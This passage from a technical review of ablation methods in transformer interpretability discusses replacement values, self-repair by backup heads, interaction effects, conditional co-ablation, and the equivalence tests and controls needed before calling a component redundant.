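Accuracy alone can hide the difference between zero and mean ablation. If the model's answer depended only on this component, zero ablation would make it give the second prompt's answer every time, which would be right for half the prompts. Mean ablation would leave it guessing, so it would also be right about half the time. An experimenter who saw 50% in both cases might conclude that both methods had removed the information. Reporting accuracy separately for each class would show the difference.

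Resampling from a balanced set is equally likely to draw a donor prompt from either class. A donor from the same class changes the signal little, and one from the other class reverses it. The average dose is therefore near 0, but few individual doses are. Ahmad and colleagues measured dose variances between 1.35 and 2.48 for the neurons they studied, compared with a variance of 1 if doses were always +1 or −1 with equal probability.

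Mean ablation isn't neutral on every pair either. If another pair has values of 2.6 and 2.4 and the overall mean is still 2, the doses are −5 and +5, because the mean is farther from both values than they are from each other. The largest dose that Ahmad and colleagues found for mean ablation had a magnitude of 5.1. The average dose also depends on the reference set. If a fraction q of its prompts belong to the same class as the current prompt, the average dose is 2q − 1. A balanced set therefore gives 0, while a set drawn entirely from the current prompt's class gives +1, which on average amounts to no ablation.

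The formula only converts a replacement into different units, so it holds however later components respond. Their response has to be measured. Ahmad and colleagues found that most of the later components they tested, including counterweights that oppose the ablated signal, responded roughly in proportion to the dose between −1 and +1. Below −1, the response leveled off. They studied one task with two classes. With more classes, the same replacement can be a different dose for each later component that reads it.

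### When zero and mean ablation disagree

The choice of replacement can change which component seems to matter. In an experiment on Gemma 2 2B, a researcher trained an SAE on layer 12 and looked for the source of a latent that fires when a word or phrase is repeated. Each test sequence contained the token pair A B and later A again, so the model should predict B. The researcher ablated the heads in layer 12 one at a time and recorded how the latent's activity changed.

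| Head | Change under zero ablation | Change under mean ablation |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | −57% | +7% |
| 0 | −19% | +4% |
| 6 | −12% | +1% |
| 2 | about 0% | +14% |

Head 3 looks like the latent's main source under zero ablation, but under mean ablation head 2 has the largest effect, and ablating it makes the latent more active. The figures come from a single run on one layer, but a change from −57% to +7% is too large to be explained by a small difference in method.

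Heads rarely output exactly zero in training, and the model may react strangely when one does. Replacing the output with its mean reduces that risk, but the researcher averaged over test sequences that all contained a repeat. If head 3 signals that a token has appeared before, that signal is part of its average, and mean ablation puts it back. This resembles the case of q = 1 above. Averaging over sequences of which half contain no repeat would be a fairer test of whether the latent depends on head 3.

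Zero and mean ablation often give similar results. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) ablated circuits, which are sets of heads and MLPs that together support a behavior. The accuracy losses under the two methods had a correlation of about 0.97 across five models and six tasks. In *Beyond Importance* (2026), mean ablation did less damage than zero ablation on a factual recall task in GPT-2 small, but both ranked the first layer's MLP as the most important component.

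*Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) helps explain when zero ablation and mean ablation agree. The study used each method to ablate the units most involved in grammatical judgments, then correlated the resulting losses. The correlations were 0.988 to 0.999 in five models whose mean activations were very close to zero, but only 0.766 for Gemma and 0.541 for GPT-2, whose means are often far from zero. When a component's mean is almost zero, the two methods are nearly the same intervention, so their agreement adds little evidence. An experimenter can check for this before running either ablation by comparing the size of the component's average output with how much the output varies.

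The replacement matters more when the experimenter keeps a small circuit and ablates everything else, because most of the model's outputs are then replaced. In *Through the Looking Glass*, Oskin (2026) reports that three replacements gave results within seven percentage points of each other when parts of a model were removed, but differed by 30 points (33% against 3%) when only a circuit was kept. Li and Janson found a similar spread on the Mary and John task, where they kept 1,000 of GPT-2 small's 32,491 connections and used the best circuit they could find for each method. The gap under optimal ablation was 62% lower than under mean ablation and 88% lower than under resampling.

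Such differences can produce a false finding. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), circuits extracted from one band of inputs seemed to work slightly better on that band. This advantage was statistically significant in every model under resample ablation but in none under mean ablation, and it reversed in Pythia-410M and Pythia-1B under zero ablation. The paper attributes the advantage to the resampled activations rather than to real specialization.

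### How each error affects a claim of redundancy

A disruptive replacement makes a dispensable component look essential. In the squaring example, the model doesn't use the sign of the component's output, yet zero and mean ablation both break the model. A researcher who finds a large loss under zero ablation should try other replacements before concluding that the component supplies information the model needs. If any constant keeps the loss within the margin on new inputs from the task, the model doesn't need the component's output to vary with the input, even if other replacements push the loss past the margin.

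The opposite error is to conclude that a component can be removed because the model still works when a replacement preserves the component's useful average. Massive activations, the extreme values that language models produce at a few positions, show how large this error can be. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024) found that setting them to zero badly damaged a model, while setting them to their average did not. In effect, they act as fixed biases. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) repeated the test on a wider range of models, reporting perplexity on Wikipedia text.

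| Model | Intact | Set to the mean | Set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2-7B | 5.13 | 5.13 | 8,976.89 |
| OLMo-7B-0724 | 7.14 | 7.14 | 15,549.53 |
| Falcon-7B | 10.89 | 10.89 | 109.65 |
| Falcon-2-11B | 4.91 | 4.91 | 5.28 |
| Phi-4-14B | 6.08 | 6.08 | 6.23 |

Mean ablation alone would make these values look equally dispensable in all five models. It correctly shows that the models don't need the values to vary with the input, but Llama 2-7B can't predict text without the values themselves. Owen and colleagues found no clear way to predict which models would still work after zeroing.

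Calling a component dispensable therefore requires stating what replaces it. A small loss under mean or optimal ablation supports the claim that a constant can replace the component. An engineer can act on that claim by deleting the component and storing the constant as a bias, which adds almost no overhead. Li and Janson note that some pruning methods already do this, training the constant that replaces a removed block. But the deployed model must be able to supply the constant. Many mean ablations use a different average at each token position, which a single stored bias can't reproduce.

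### Deleting a layer

Deleting a layer from a model is closest to zero ablation, because the layer then adds nothing to the residual stream. But a published zero-ablation result may not describe the same change. Li and Janson, for example, zero a component's output at every token position except the first. Their prompts all begin with the same padding token, so the output there is constant and carries no information about the input. Leaving it in place is reasonable for measuring information, but deleting the layer would remove that output too.

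Massive activations often occur at the first token, and in Llama 2-7B they emerge within a single layer. Zeroing that layer's output everywhere except the first token would leave those activations in place, so the layer could look far safer to remove than it is. Position-by-position mean ablation would have the same problem, because it restores the constant value at the first token.

To test physical removal, an engineer therefore has to delete the layer from a copy of the model, at every position, and run that copy. If the engineer plans to leave a bias in the layer's place, the copy should include it. A good score under another replacement is a reason to try the deletion, but the decision should rest on the loss measured on the edited copy.

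## Why can ablating one component at a time miss its backups?

Even with a well-chosen replacement value, ablating an important component can do little damage, because other components may make up for the loss. This happens in GPT-2 small on the Mary and John task from the last section, where the model has to name the person who gets the apple. *Interpretability in the Wild* traced how the model does this and found three attention heads, called name movers, that help write the right name to the output. It also found eight backup name movers, which matter much more once the main three are ablated.

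Researchers usually score this task by the margin between the two names' logits, the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, measured an average margin of 2.57 in the intact model. Ablating all three name movers lowered the margin by only 0.28, to 2.29, while the backups' direct contribution to it rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Ablating the name movers and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the individual effects.

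This partial survival of a behavior is called self-repair. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found it in a 7-billion-parameter model completing factual statements. In their examples, ablating one attention layer made a later attention layer contribute more to the answer. Some late MLPs also worked against the answer, and did so less strongly after the ablation. The model developed these backups without dropout, which switches off random components during training and would have been an obvious explanation for them.

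In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) ablated single heads in several families of models on ordinary text. They compared the change in the correct token's logit with the change in the head's direct effect, the part of the logit that comes straight from the head's output. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the logit and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the rest of the model has made up the other 0.3. They found some self-repair after ablating many of the heads in later layers, but it was incomplete and varied a lot from token to token. Sometimes the model more than made up for the lost head, and the prediction improved.

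Some of this repair comes from rescaling rather than from another head or MLP. Just before the output, the model rescales the residual stream to a standard size. Removing a head tends to shrink the stream, so the rescaling enlarges what is left. Suppose the logit is 10, the head supplies 0.5 of it, and the enlargement is 2%. The remaining 9.5 becomes 9.69, so the logit falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5. Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling may account for 30% of the repair. Another part came from small sets of neurons, different for each prompt, that normally erase some of what earlier components wrote. Rushing and Nanda thought it unlikely that a single clear mechanism explains the repair.

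### The interaction between two components

A test for backups needs at least three ablations: A alone, B alone, and both together. If effect(A) is the damage from ablating A, the interaction between A and B is

I = effect(A and B) − effect(A) − effect(B).

Suppose that a model gets 1 point for a task and 0 without the components it needs.

| How the model uses A and B | Effect of ablating A | Effect of ablating B | Effect of ablating both | I |
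|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either one is enough | 0 | 0 | 1 | +1 |
| Each supplies half | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| It needs both | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |

The first row shows redundancy in the strict sense, where ablating one component at a time has no visible effect. The effects in that row are super-additive, because ablating the components together does more damage than the sum of the damage from ablating each alone. The effects in the last row are sub-additive.

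A and B can carry the same information in all three rows. Suppose each writes a 1 into the same slot, and a later unit reads the total. If the unit fires above 0.5, either component is enough. If it fires only above 1.5, both are needed. If it passes the total on unchanged, each component supplies half. The sign of I therefore depends on what later layers do with the two components' outputs, not just on how similar those outputs are.

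Testing pairs can also miss backups. If any one of three components is enough to produce a behavior, ablating one or two of them has an effect of 0, so the pairwise interactions are also 0. Only ablating all three shows that the behavior depends on them. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, which form 487,344 sets of three, and an experimenter rarely knows in advance how many backups there are.

The interaction also depends on what the experimenter measures. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (Khemais, 2026) constructs cases in which deleting any single component leaves the decision unchanged, although nothing in the model compensates. In a small example, the sign of the margin is the decision, and two components each add 3 to the margin on one input, for a total of 6, and −1 on a matched input, for a total of −2. Deleting one component leaves margins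 of 3 and −1, so both decisions stand. Deleting both leaves margins of 0 and no decision. Scored by decisions, each single deletion has an effect of 0 and the joint deletion has an effect of 1, so the components look like a pair of backups. But each deletion removes half of the original margin, so I is 0 when effects are measured on the margin.

If the experimenter instead pastes one component's value from the first input into the second, the second input's margin goes from −2 to +2 and the decision flips. This swap moves the margin by the difference between the component's two values, here 4, while deletion moves it by the value itself, here 1. A component can therefore look decisive when swapped and dispensable when deleted, even without self-repair.

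### Two studies that read sub-additive effects as redundancy

Some papers use "redundancy" for a negative interaction. Rai and Ganguly (2026), in *Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, studied a small transformer that decides whether a top quark produced a given jet, a spray of particles from a collision in an accelerator. They zeroed the six most important heads in pairs, and in most pairs the joint damage was less than the sum of the damage from zeroing each head alone. They take this as the expected sign of redundancy, reasoning that when one head is missing, another with a similar output partly compensates.

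Compensation would have the opposite effect, making the damage from removing both heads greater than the sum of the damage from removing each alone. If a second head makes up for the first, removing only the first does little damage, and the full effect appears only when both are gone.

The figures for heads in the same layer are also strange. For every pair of heads, Rai and Ganguly report the sum of the damage from ablating each head alone, and from these sums we can work out each head's own effect. Damage here is the fall in the model's average log-odds for "top quark" on real top jets.

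| Heads zeroed | Larger single effect | Smaller single effect | Joint effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 0, heads 1 and 2 | 1.51 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Layer 1, heads 3 and 0 | 1.50 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Layer 1, heads 3 and 1 | 1.50 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Layer 1, heads 0 and 1 | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The joint effect equals the smaller single effect in all four pairs. If both heads were zeroed, then zeroing head 2 in layer 0 would undo half the damage from zeroing head 1. It seems more likely that the second mask in a layer replaced the first, so only one head was zeroed at a time. If the code went through the heads from most to least important, as the paper lists them, this mistake would produce exactly these numbers. These pairs are also the paper's strongest cases of redundancy, so someone should rerun them before relying on the conclusion.

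Pairs in different layers don't have this problem. Head 1 in layer 0 has interactions of −0.31 to −0.44 with the four later heads in the set, and separate experiments in the same paper indicate that it feeds all four. A chain would produce this pattern even though its heads don't back each other up. Removing head 1 leaves the later heads with less to pass on, so removing them too does less additional damage.

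Kendiukhov (2026), in *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy*, makes a similar inference about Geneformer, the gene-activity model from the section on correlation. Kendiukhov ablated SAE latents in groups of three, in 200 cells per group, and measured how latents at layer 17 responded. The summary figure was

R = |d(A, B and C)| / (|d(A)| + |d(B)| + |d(C)|),

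where d is the change in a layer-17 latent, in units of its standard deviation. R was 0.59 on average for latents from the same biological pathway, and the equivalent ratio for pairs was 0.74. Out of 5,000 responses, 94.1% were sub-additive and 0.14% were super-additive. Kendiukhov concludes that each latent carries a redundant copy of its pathway's information.

If one copy were enough, though, ablating a single latent would change little and ablating all three would change a lot. Such super-additive responses hardly occur. Each group's latents came from layers 0, 5 and 11, so the earlier ones may well feed the later ones, which again suggests a chain.

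The absolute values in the formula also lower R. If one latent raises the target by 1 and another lowers it by 1, ablating both changes nothing and R is 0, even though the two effects add. For normally distributed effects with random signs and no interaction, R would be about 0.7 for pairs and just under 0.6 for groups of three, close to what Kendiukhov reports. Some of the sub-additivity is probably real, though, because with random signs alone, all three signs would agree in a quarter of cases and R would then be 1, but only 5.8% of the responses were additive.

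One group mixed latents from different pathways, and its R was 0.56, slightly lower than for related latents. If shared pathway information caused the sub-additivity, we would expect the mixed group to have a higher R, though one group is very little evidence.

A negative interaction is still useful to an engineer who has already decided to remove A, because removing B as well will do less additional damage than removing B alone would. It is not evidence that either component can be removed while the other stays.

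### Conditional co-ablation

A more direct way to look for backups is to remove the main components first and then see which other components have become important. Gong and colleagues turned this into a procedure called conditional co-ablation (CoAx) and proved that some scores from the intact model can't replace it.

Their proof uses a model whose answer score is

q + (1 − q) × b.

Here q is 1 while the main components are present and 0 once they are gone. b is the activation of a backup, and n is the activation of a component that isn't connected to the answer. Both b and n are 1.

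In the intact model, the answer score is 1 + 0 × b, so neither ablating b nor changing it slightly has any effect. The same is true of n. Any method that uses only a component's own activation, its gradient (how the output responds to small changes in it) and the effect of ablating it alone must therefore rank b and n equally. Once the main components are removed, the answer score equals b. Ablating b then lowers the score from 1 to 0, while ablating n still has no effect.

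The proof doesn't cover every measurement of an intact model. A score computed from the weights could distinguish b, which has a route to the answer, from n, which doesn't. Real backups also aren't perfectly dormant. GPT-2 small's backups contribute 0.57 before any ablation. Experiments are therefore needed to determine how much the proof matters in practice.

The procedure takes a main set of components, which the researcher has to supply, and a list of candidates.

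1. Run the intact model on a set of prompts and record its logits.
2. Ablate each candidate alone and measure how far the logits move.
3. Ablate the whole main set and record the new logits.
4. With the main set still out, ablate each candidate again and measure how far the logits move from this new baseline.
5. Subtract the result of step 2 from the result of step 4, and rank the candidates by the difference.

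Gong and colleagues measure how far the logits move by taking the variance of their changes across the vocabulary, weighted by the intact model's probabilities, so changes to tokens with very low probability count for little. Without the subtraction in step 5, a head that was important all along would also rank highly.

If the main set contains one component, the change in a candidate's effect on each logit between steps 2 and 4 is the interaction I. For a larger set, Gong and colleagues prove that this change is the sum of all the interactions between the candidate and any part of the set, including three-way interactions, which tests of pairs miss. The method finds the sum without calculating each term separately. It needs two runs per candidate plus two shared ones, or 284 for the 141 candidate heads in GPT-2 small. Testing the 1,024 heads of Llama 3.1-8B took six minutes on one GPU. Because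 the terms can cancel, the method might miss a head that backs up one member of the set and relays another's signal.

To test CoAx, Gong and colleagues gave it the three name movers and checked how highly it ranked the eight known backups. They scored the ranking by AUC, the same measure as the AUROC in the earlier Geneformer study, so a random ranking would score about 0.5.

| How they ranked the heads | AUC |
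|---|---|
| Best attribution score from the intact model | 0.665 |
| Effect after removing the name movers, with no subtraction | 0.758 |
| CoAx | 0.941 |
| CoAx with the wrong heads as the main set | 0.40 |

For the last row, Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random sets of three heads and kept the 16 that best matched the name movers in depth, damage to the task and size of the change in output. Removing these sets didn't expose the backups, so CoAx is not just detecting heads that become important after any disturbance of that size. Rescaling doesn't explain the result either, because the AUC rose to 0.983 when they held the normalization fixed.

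Only eight of the 141 heads are backups, so a ranking can have an AUC of 0.941 and still place a few wrong heads near the top. Average precision, which drops more when wrong heads rank near the top, was 0.557 out of 1 for CoAx, compared with 0.098 for the best intact-model score.

The labels also favor CoAx. As Ahmad and colleagues point out, researchers originally found the backup name movers by ablating the main ones and looking for what changed. A score that works the same way therefore has an advantage over any score computed from the intact model.

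In another experiment, which doesn't rely on the labels, Gong and colleagues removed the name movers and then held eight other heads at their outputs from the intact model, so they couldn't respond to the removal. Holding CoAx's top eight lowered the margin by a further 0.90, compared with 0.57 for the eight known backups and 0.27 for eight random heads, although the random result varied widely. The response of the heads that CoAx chose seems to support the answer.

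The evidence is weaker outside this circuit. In 11 of 12 tests covering four kinds of head, CoAx's ranking agreed with how much repair each head contributed, but the average rank correlation across the tests was only about 0.12. On eight other models, the heads CoAx selected completed a circuit for copying repeated text better than random heads did. They outperformed each model's next-best copying heads on five of the eight models.

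### Backups or counterweights?

Ahmad and colleagues argue that some later components oppose the main signal all the time, in proportion to its strength. In their account, an ablation that weakens the signal also weakens the opposition, which looks like repair even though no backup component has switched on. The late MLPs whose opposition McGrath and colleagues saw weaken would fit this description.

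Their experiments used the true-or-false statements and the dose scale from the last section, on which +1 leaves the source of the signal alone, 0 removes its preference for either answer and −1 reverses it. A later component's contribution, E, is how much of the margin the model loses when that component takes the value it would have on the opposite statement. According to Ahmad and colleagues, between doses of −1 and +1 the contribution follows a straight line:

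E(dose) = own + γ × dose.

The first term is what the component contributes at a dose of 0, and γ is a fixed slope. A component with a negative slope is a counterweight, and one with a positive slope is a relay.

Suppose own is 0.5 and γ is −1.5. In the intact model the component contributes −1, so it works against the right answer. At a dose of 0 it contributes +0.5, and at −1 it contributes +2. Its response to the signal is the same throughout, but someone who compared only the intact and ablated models would see it go from hindering to helping and might conclude that it had taken over.

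Both accounts predict that a component's contribution will rise after a deletion, so a single deletion can't distinguish them, but the way the contribution rises as the signal is reduced can. If the component switches on, its contribution should stay level until the signal has fallen far enough, while a counterweight should respond to even a small reduction. Ahmad and colleagues fitted lines to the results at doses of +1, 0 and −1, then tested them at +½ and −½. The typical error was 9% of the range over which a component responded. Across four language models, the lines explained 65–91% of the variation at the new doses.

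Of the 81 directions they tested (mostly single neurons and parts of heads), 68 had a slope reliably different from zero: 52 counterweights and 16 relays. Slope size had a rank correlation of 0.73 with how closely the component's input weights lined up with the source's output, which supports the idea that the connection exists before any ablation.

The count of 68 is weaker support for the law than it looks, because a component that switched on partway would also have a nonzero slope. The half doses are a better test of a straight line, but those results are averages over roughly 500 pairs of statements. If a component switched on at a different dose for each pair, the average could still rise almost steadily. Results for individual pairs would help show whether this happens. Ahmad and colleagues also chose directions whose weights promote or suppress words for truth and falsehood, so the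 ratio of counterweights to relays may be different for other directions.

They also ran the test on GPT-2 small's name task. Seven of the ten heads that the intervention could reach followed the law, and all seven were counterweights. A component with a negative slope can still help overall if its own term is large enough, so this result is consistent with the finding that the backups contribute +0.57 in the intact model. The CoAx experiments also fit a gradual response, since the backups contributed more with each additional name mover that Gong and colleagues removed.

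The interaction alone doesn't show whether a component is a counterweight or a spare, which matters when deciding what to remove. Suppose a source adds 10 to the margin and a counterweight subtracts 7 in response, for a total of 3.

| Ablated | Margin | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Source | 0 | 3 |
| Counterweight | 10 | −7 |
| Both | 0 | 3 |

The interaction I is 3 − 3 + 7 = +7, which is strongly super-additive even though the model has no backup. If it had one, ablating both components would do more damage than ablating the source alone. Reports of joint ablations should therefore give the effects of ablating each component and both together, not just I. In GPT-2 small, preventing the known backups from responding after the name movers had been ablated increased the damage by a further 0.57, so those heads do support the answer, whichever account of the mechanism is right.

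### Ablating groups and shared directions

CoAx needs a main set to start from. When the main components are unknown, an experimenter can instead ablate a whole group of components that seem to work together. Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, formed such groups from the weights alone by measuring how closely each head's output lines up with what later heads read. In GPT-2 small, one group of 30 heads contained all five of the model's induction heads, which copy the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current one.

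The test text was 128 random tokens followed by an exact repeat. A model can predict the second half well only by copying, so Wang measured how much lower the loss was there than in the first half. Fixing the 30 heads at their average outputs removed 94.7% of this gain, compared with a median of 1.9% for random sets with the same number of heads in each layer. Fixing only the five induction heads removed 60.8%, so testing those five alone would have missed about a third of the mechanism.

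Wang describes the other 25 heads as redundant, with almost no effect when ablated one at a time. Some of them could instead be earlier steps in the computation, since induction heads depend on heads that pass on information about the previous token. Ablating the 25 without the five would help distinguish these explanations. If that destroyed less than 33.9% of the gain (94.7 minus 60.8), the interaction between the two groups would be positive, as we would expect if one could partly replace the other.

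Ablating a group can also miss copies of a feature that lie outside it. The alternative is to remove the feature's direction from everything that writes it. For a direction v of length 1, this means replacing each vector x with

x − (x · v)v.

Oskin (2026), in *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer*, compared ablating single units with removing directions from a layer's whole output in a 125-million-parameter language model. Some of the model's MLP units compute explicit logical combinations, such as "A and not B". One unit in the first layer separates common function words and punctuation from words with more content. Ablating it changed the loss by less than 0.001 nats (a rise of 1 nat multiplies perplexity by about 2.7). Removing the same distinction as a direction from the layer's whole output raised the loss 148 times as much as removing a random direction. For a second unit,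 which tracks sentence boundaries, the factor was 228.

Oskin concludes that when many units share a feature, ablating units understates how much the feature matters. That seems right, but the factors are hard to interpret without knowing the effect of ablating the random direction, which may be tiny. A random direction also probably carries much less activity than one the layer uses heavily, so a comparison that removed equal amounts of activity would be stricter. The two ablations also test different things, because even if the feature matters, an engineer could safely delete the first unit as long as the others stay.

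When Oskin removed the logical units from every layer at once, the loss rose by 5.16 nats, whereas the increases from removing them one layer at a time add up to about 3.5. This is consistent with layers partly compensating for each other, but large ablations may also do extra damage by putting the model into states that never occurred in training. Removing the same number of ordinary units from every layer raised the loss by 4.63 nats.

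Removing a direction everywhere can be even more disruptive. Wang used the weights to choose two directions linked to position in the text and deleted them from the residual stream before every layer. In six models this removed 82–96% of the copying gain, while deleting two random directions removed at most 3%. But deleting the position directions also raised the loss on ordinary text by 1.3 to 9.7 nats, which multiplies perplexity by about 4 to 16,000. In the three Pythia models the rise was at least 8 nats. A model that damaged can hardly predict text, so its failure to copy doesn't show that the two directions are used specifically for copying.

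## Which controls and statistics does a claim of redundancy need?

Finding no significant drop in accuracy can be weak evidence that a component is dispensable, even when the experimenter has chosen a sensible replacement value and tested for backups. An ordinary significance test measures the evidence against the assumption that the ablation changed nothing, and a small evaluation may provide too little evidence to detect even a large loss. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, warns psychologists against the same mistake of reading a non-significant result as proof that an effect is absent.

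Equivalence testing starts from the opposite assumption, that the true change is at least some margin m. The experimenter fixes m in advance as the largest change that would still count as negligible, and the component passes only if the data rule out the starting assumption. The usual procedure, TOST, uses two one-sided tests, one to rule out a loss of m or more and the other to rule out a gain of m or more, each with a 5% chance of error. *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments* (2026) proves that both tests pass exactly when the 90% confidence interval for the change lies between −m and +m.

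### A margin of one point

Suppose the margin is one accuracy point, and the intact and ablated models answer the same n questions. The ablation breaks b answers that were right and fixes f that were wrong. Then

change = (f − b) / n,

standard error = √((b + f)/n − change²) / √n,

and the 90% interval is the change plus or minus 1.645 standard errors.

| Questions | Broken | Fixed | Change in points | 90% interval | Conclusion |
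|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 30 | 25 | −0.5 | −1.7 to +0.7 | neither a loss nor equivalence |
| 10,000 | 300 | 250 | −0.5 | −0.9 to −0.1 | a real loss, but within the margin |

Many papers would report the first result as "no significant drop", though the data are compatible with a loss of 1.7 points. In the second, removing the component causes a statistically significant loss, but the equivalence test shows that the loss is smaller than one point. The component is therefore dispensable at that margin.

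An engineer who cares only about losses can check just the lower end of the interval, since a gain is no reason to keep a component. Calling the component idle requires stronger evidence. In the larger test, the ablation changed 550 answers, although the net change was only 50, so the component affects what the model answers.

*Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) compared compressed language models with their originals in 1,707 cases and measured churn, the answers that changed between the two. The median churn was about five times the median net change in accuracy. In 145 comparisons the two models had exactly the same accuracy, but in 128 of those they got different questions right.

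Churn also determines how many questions a test needs. If a fraction d of the answers change between right and wrong, Singh's formula is

n = ((1.645 + 0.842) × √d / m)².

With d = 0.055 and a margin of one point, this gives about 3,400 questions. If the true change is zero, the chance of passing with that many questions is about 60%, because both one-sided tests have to pass, and not the 80% Singh describes. Reaching 80% requires using 1.282 in place of 0.842, which raises the number to about 4,700 questions. If the true loss is half a point, only half the margin is left, and the test needs about 13,600.

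Published evaluations are often too small to show whether a compressed model performs as well as its original. In 69% of the 1,398 comparisons involving older, community-made compressed models, the data showed neither a difference nor equivalence within two points. Singh also examined 16 published claims that a compressed model was as good as its original, and none had stated a margin in advance.

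### Choosing the margin

The choice of equivalence margin can decide the result. *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (2026) compared ten pairs of language models that differ in how they route tokens to subnetworks. Five pairs were equivalent with a margin of 0.02 in the loss, and all ten were equivalent with a margin of 0.03. An experimenter who picked the margin after seeing these results could have reported either result.

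The margin should be based on how large a loss in performance would matter to someone. *Making 'null effects' informative* gives an example from medicine, where researchers treat 9 mm on a 100 mm pain scale as the smallest important difference because patients with back pain start to report feeling slightly better at that point. For a deployed model, the margin could be the smallest loss that its users would notice or pay to avoid.

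*Gradient Concentration, Not Weight Saliency, Explains Representation-Level Class Unlearning* (2026) instead based its margin on the variation between training runs, about three to four points, and on the judgment that a difference this small would not matter in practice. The second condition matters because, if noise alone set the margin, a noisier experiment would get a wider margin and pass more easily. Ablating a finished model involves no retraining, so variation between training runs does not justify tolerating a loss in that model.

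### Could the test have found a loss?

A component can pass an equivalence test because the ablation never removed it. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, found this error in existing code for GPT-2 small. An attention layer places its heads' outputs side by side and then multiplies them by a matrix that mixes them. The code zeroed one head's slice after the mixing, which removed part of every head's output. Huang compared this code with a corrected version on a task that required copying a word from earlier in the prompt. The effects measured by the two versions had a correlation of 0.057 across the 144 heads, and their lists of the five most important heads shared no heads.

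Huang's remedy was a set of automatic tests confirming that the ablation zeroes only the chosen head's slice and that turning the ablation off restores the original output exactly. An experimenter can also measure how much the ablation changes the model's later states, as Kendiukhov did for Geneformer. If they don't change at all, either the intervention failed or the component was already at its replacement value.

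The test also needs a score that ablation can lower. GPT-2 small got 0% on Huang's arithmetic questions, so no ablation could have lowered its accuracy. It got 99.5% on the copying task, where an ablation could make the model much less confident without changing its top answer. Huang therefore measured the log-probability of the right answer, which can fall in both cases.

A positive control tests the whole set-up by ablating something already known to matter, using the same code, questions and score. If the test misses that loss too, it provides little evidence about the component under study. *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* included a similar check, a model with a different kind of router. That model's loss differed from the best of the others by 0.033 (90% interval 0.025 to 0.041), so the test could detect a difference of that size. In the Geneformer study, a positive control in the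 late layers could have shown whether the measurement detected changes there.

### Matched random controls

A matched control ablates other components that are equal in number, activity and size. Matching on activity matters because most SAE latents are off on any given prompt, and removing a latent that is off changes nothing.

Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, looked for latents in Gemma 2 2B that were active on at least 90% of the prompts for a task. They then zeroed all of that task's latents together, adding back the SAE's reconstruction error. In one task, the model had to spot trigger words in the prompt and answer with the label assigned to them. Removing nine latents cut accuracy from 100% to 18.4%. When the researchers instead removed control sets of nine latents with similar firing rates and strengths, accuracy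 averaged 93.6% across 20 sets, with a standard deviation of 4.0 points. Removing the selected latents lowered accuracy more than the average control did in all 12 combinations of task and SAE, though sometimes only slightly. For one SAE on a copying task, accuracy was 95.7% without the selected latents and averaged 98.3% without the controls.

These controls show that the nine latents contribute something that similarly active latents don't. They also show that "no worse than random" is too weak a standard for redundancy. Ablating the random sets lowered accuracy by 6.4 points on average, so a set that did the same damage would far exceed a one-point margin. That figure probably overstates the net loss, because Hoang and colleagues tested only prompts that the intact model had answered correctly, so ablation could break answers but not fix any.

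For a redundancy claim, random controls are most useful for judging the method used to pick the component, as in the earlier comparison of similarity-based and random removal in image models.

One random set is rarely enough as a control. Kadir and Sonntag (2026), in *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?*, studied sets of 100 attention heads in Qwen3-VL-8B, a vision–language model. They forced each set to attend to a chosen part of an image and scored how far the model's answer followed. Random sets with the same number of heads in each layer scored from −0.34 to +0.84, while the 12 sets selected by their attention patterns scored from −0.30 to +0.17. A single random set could therefore have made any of the 12 look better or worse than chance, depending on the draw.

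Kadir and Sonntag therefore drew many random sets and ranked each selected set among them. If b of R random sets score at least as high as the selected one, the p-value is

p = (b + 1) / (R + 1).

With 20 random sets, p can't go below 0.048.

### Many components, many tests

Suppose an experimenter ablates 144 heads one at a time on 1,000 questions, and removing any one of them actually lowers accuracy by 1.5 points. If the errors are independent and have the standard error in the first row of the table, the best of the 144 results would typically be an apparent gain of almost half a point. The lower end of its 90% interval would be about −0.8 points, so removing that head would appear to meet a one-point limit on losses.

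Testing that head again on new questions would usually expose the mistake. Huang used half of the copying examples to choose the five most important heads and tested them on the other half. There, removing one of these heads lowered the log-probability of the right answer by 0.412 on average, compared with 0.029 for heads in 1,000 random sets of five.

An experimenter who can't collect new data can instead correct for the number of tests. The Holm correction multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of tests, the next smallest by one fewer, and so on. Kadir and Sonntag had 12 selected sets to test. With 20 random sets each, the smallest possible p-value after correction would have been 0.57, so no result could have been significant. For their two strongest candidates they drew 250 random sets, which lowered the corrected value to 0.048.

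In a claim of redundancy, the correction for multiple comparisons belongs on the equivalence tests, where it widens the intervals. Correcting ordinary significance tests makes losses harder to detect, so more components look dispensable. If the component in the 10,000-question example were one of 144 candidates, dividing the 5% error rate by 144 would widen its interval to about −1.3 to +0.3, and the component would no longer pass. An engineer who plans to remove several components together can avoid most of this correction by testing the final combination once on new questions, which is needed anyway because some components may act as backups for others.

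Repeating the experiment also guards against chance results. In Huang's first run, the five heads seemed to matter more for copying than for arithmetic, with a p-value of 0.078. In a larger rerun that Huang had committed to in advance, the difference shrank and the p-value rose to 0.274.

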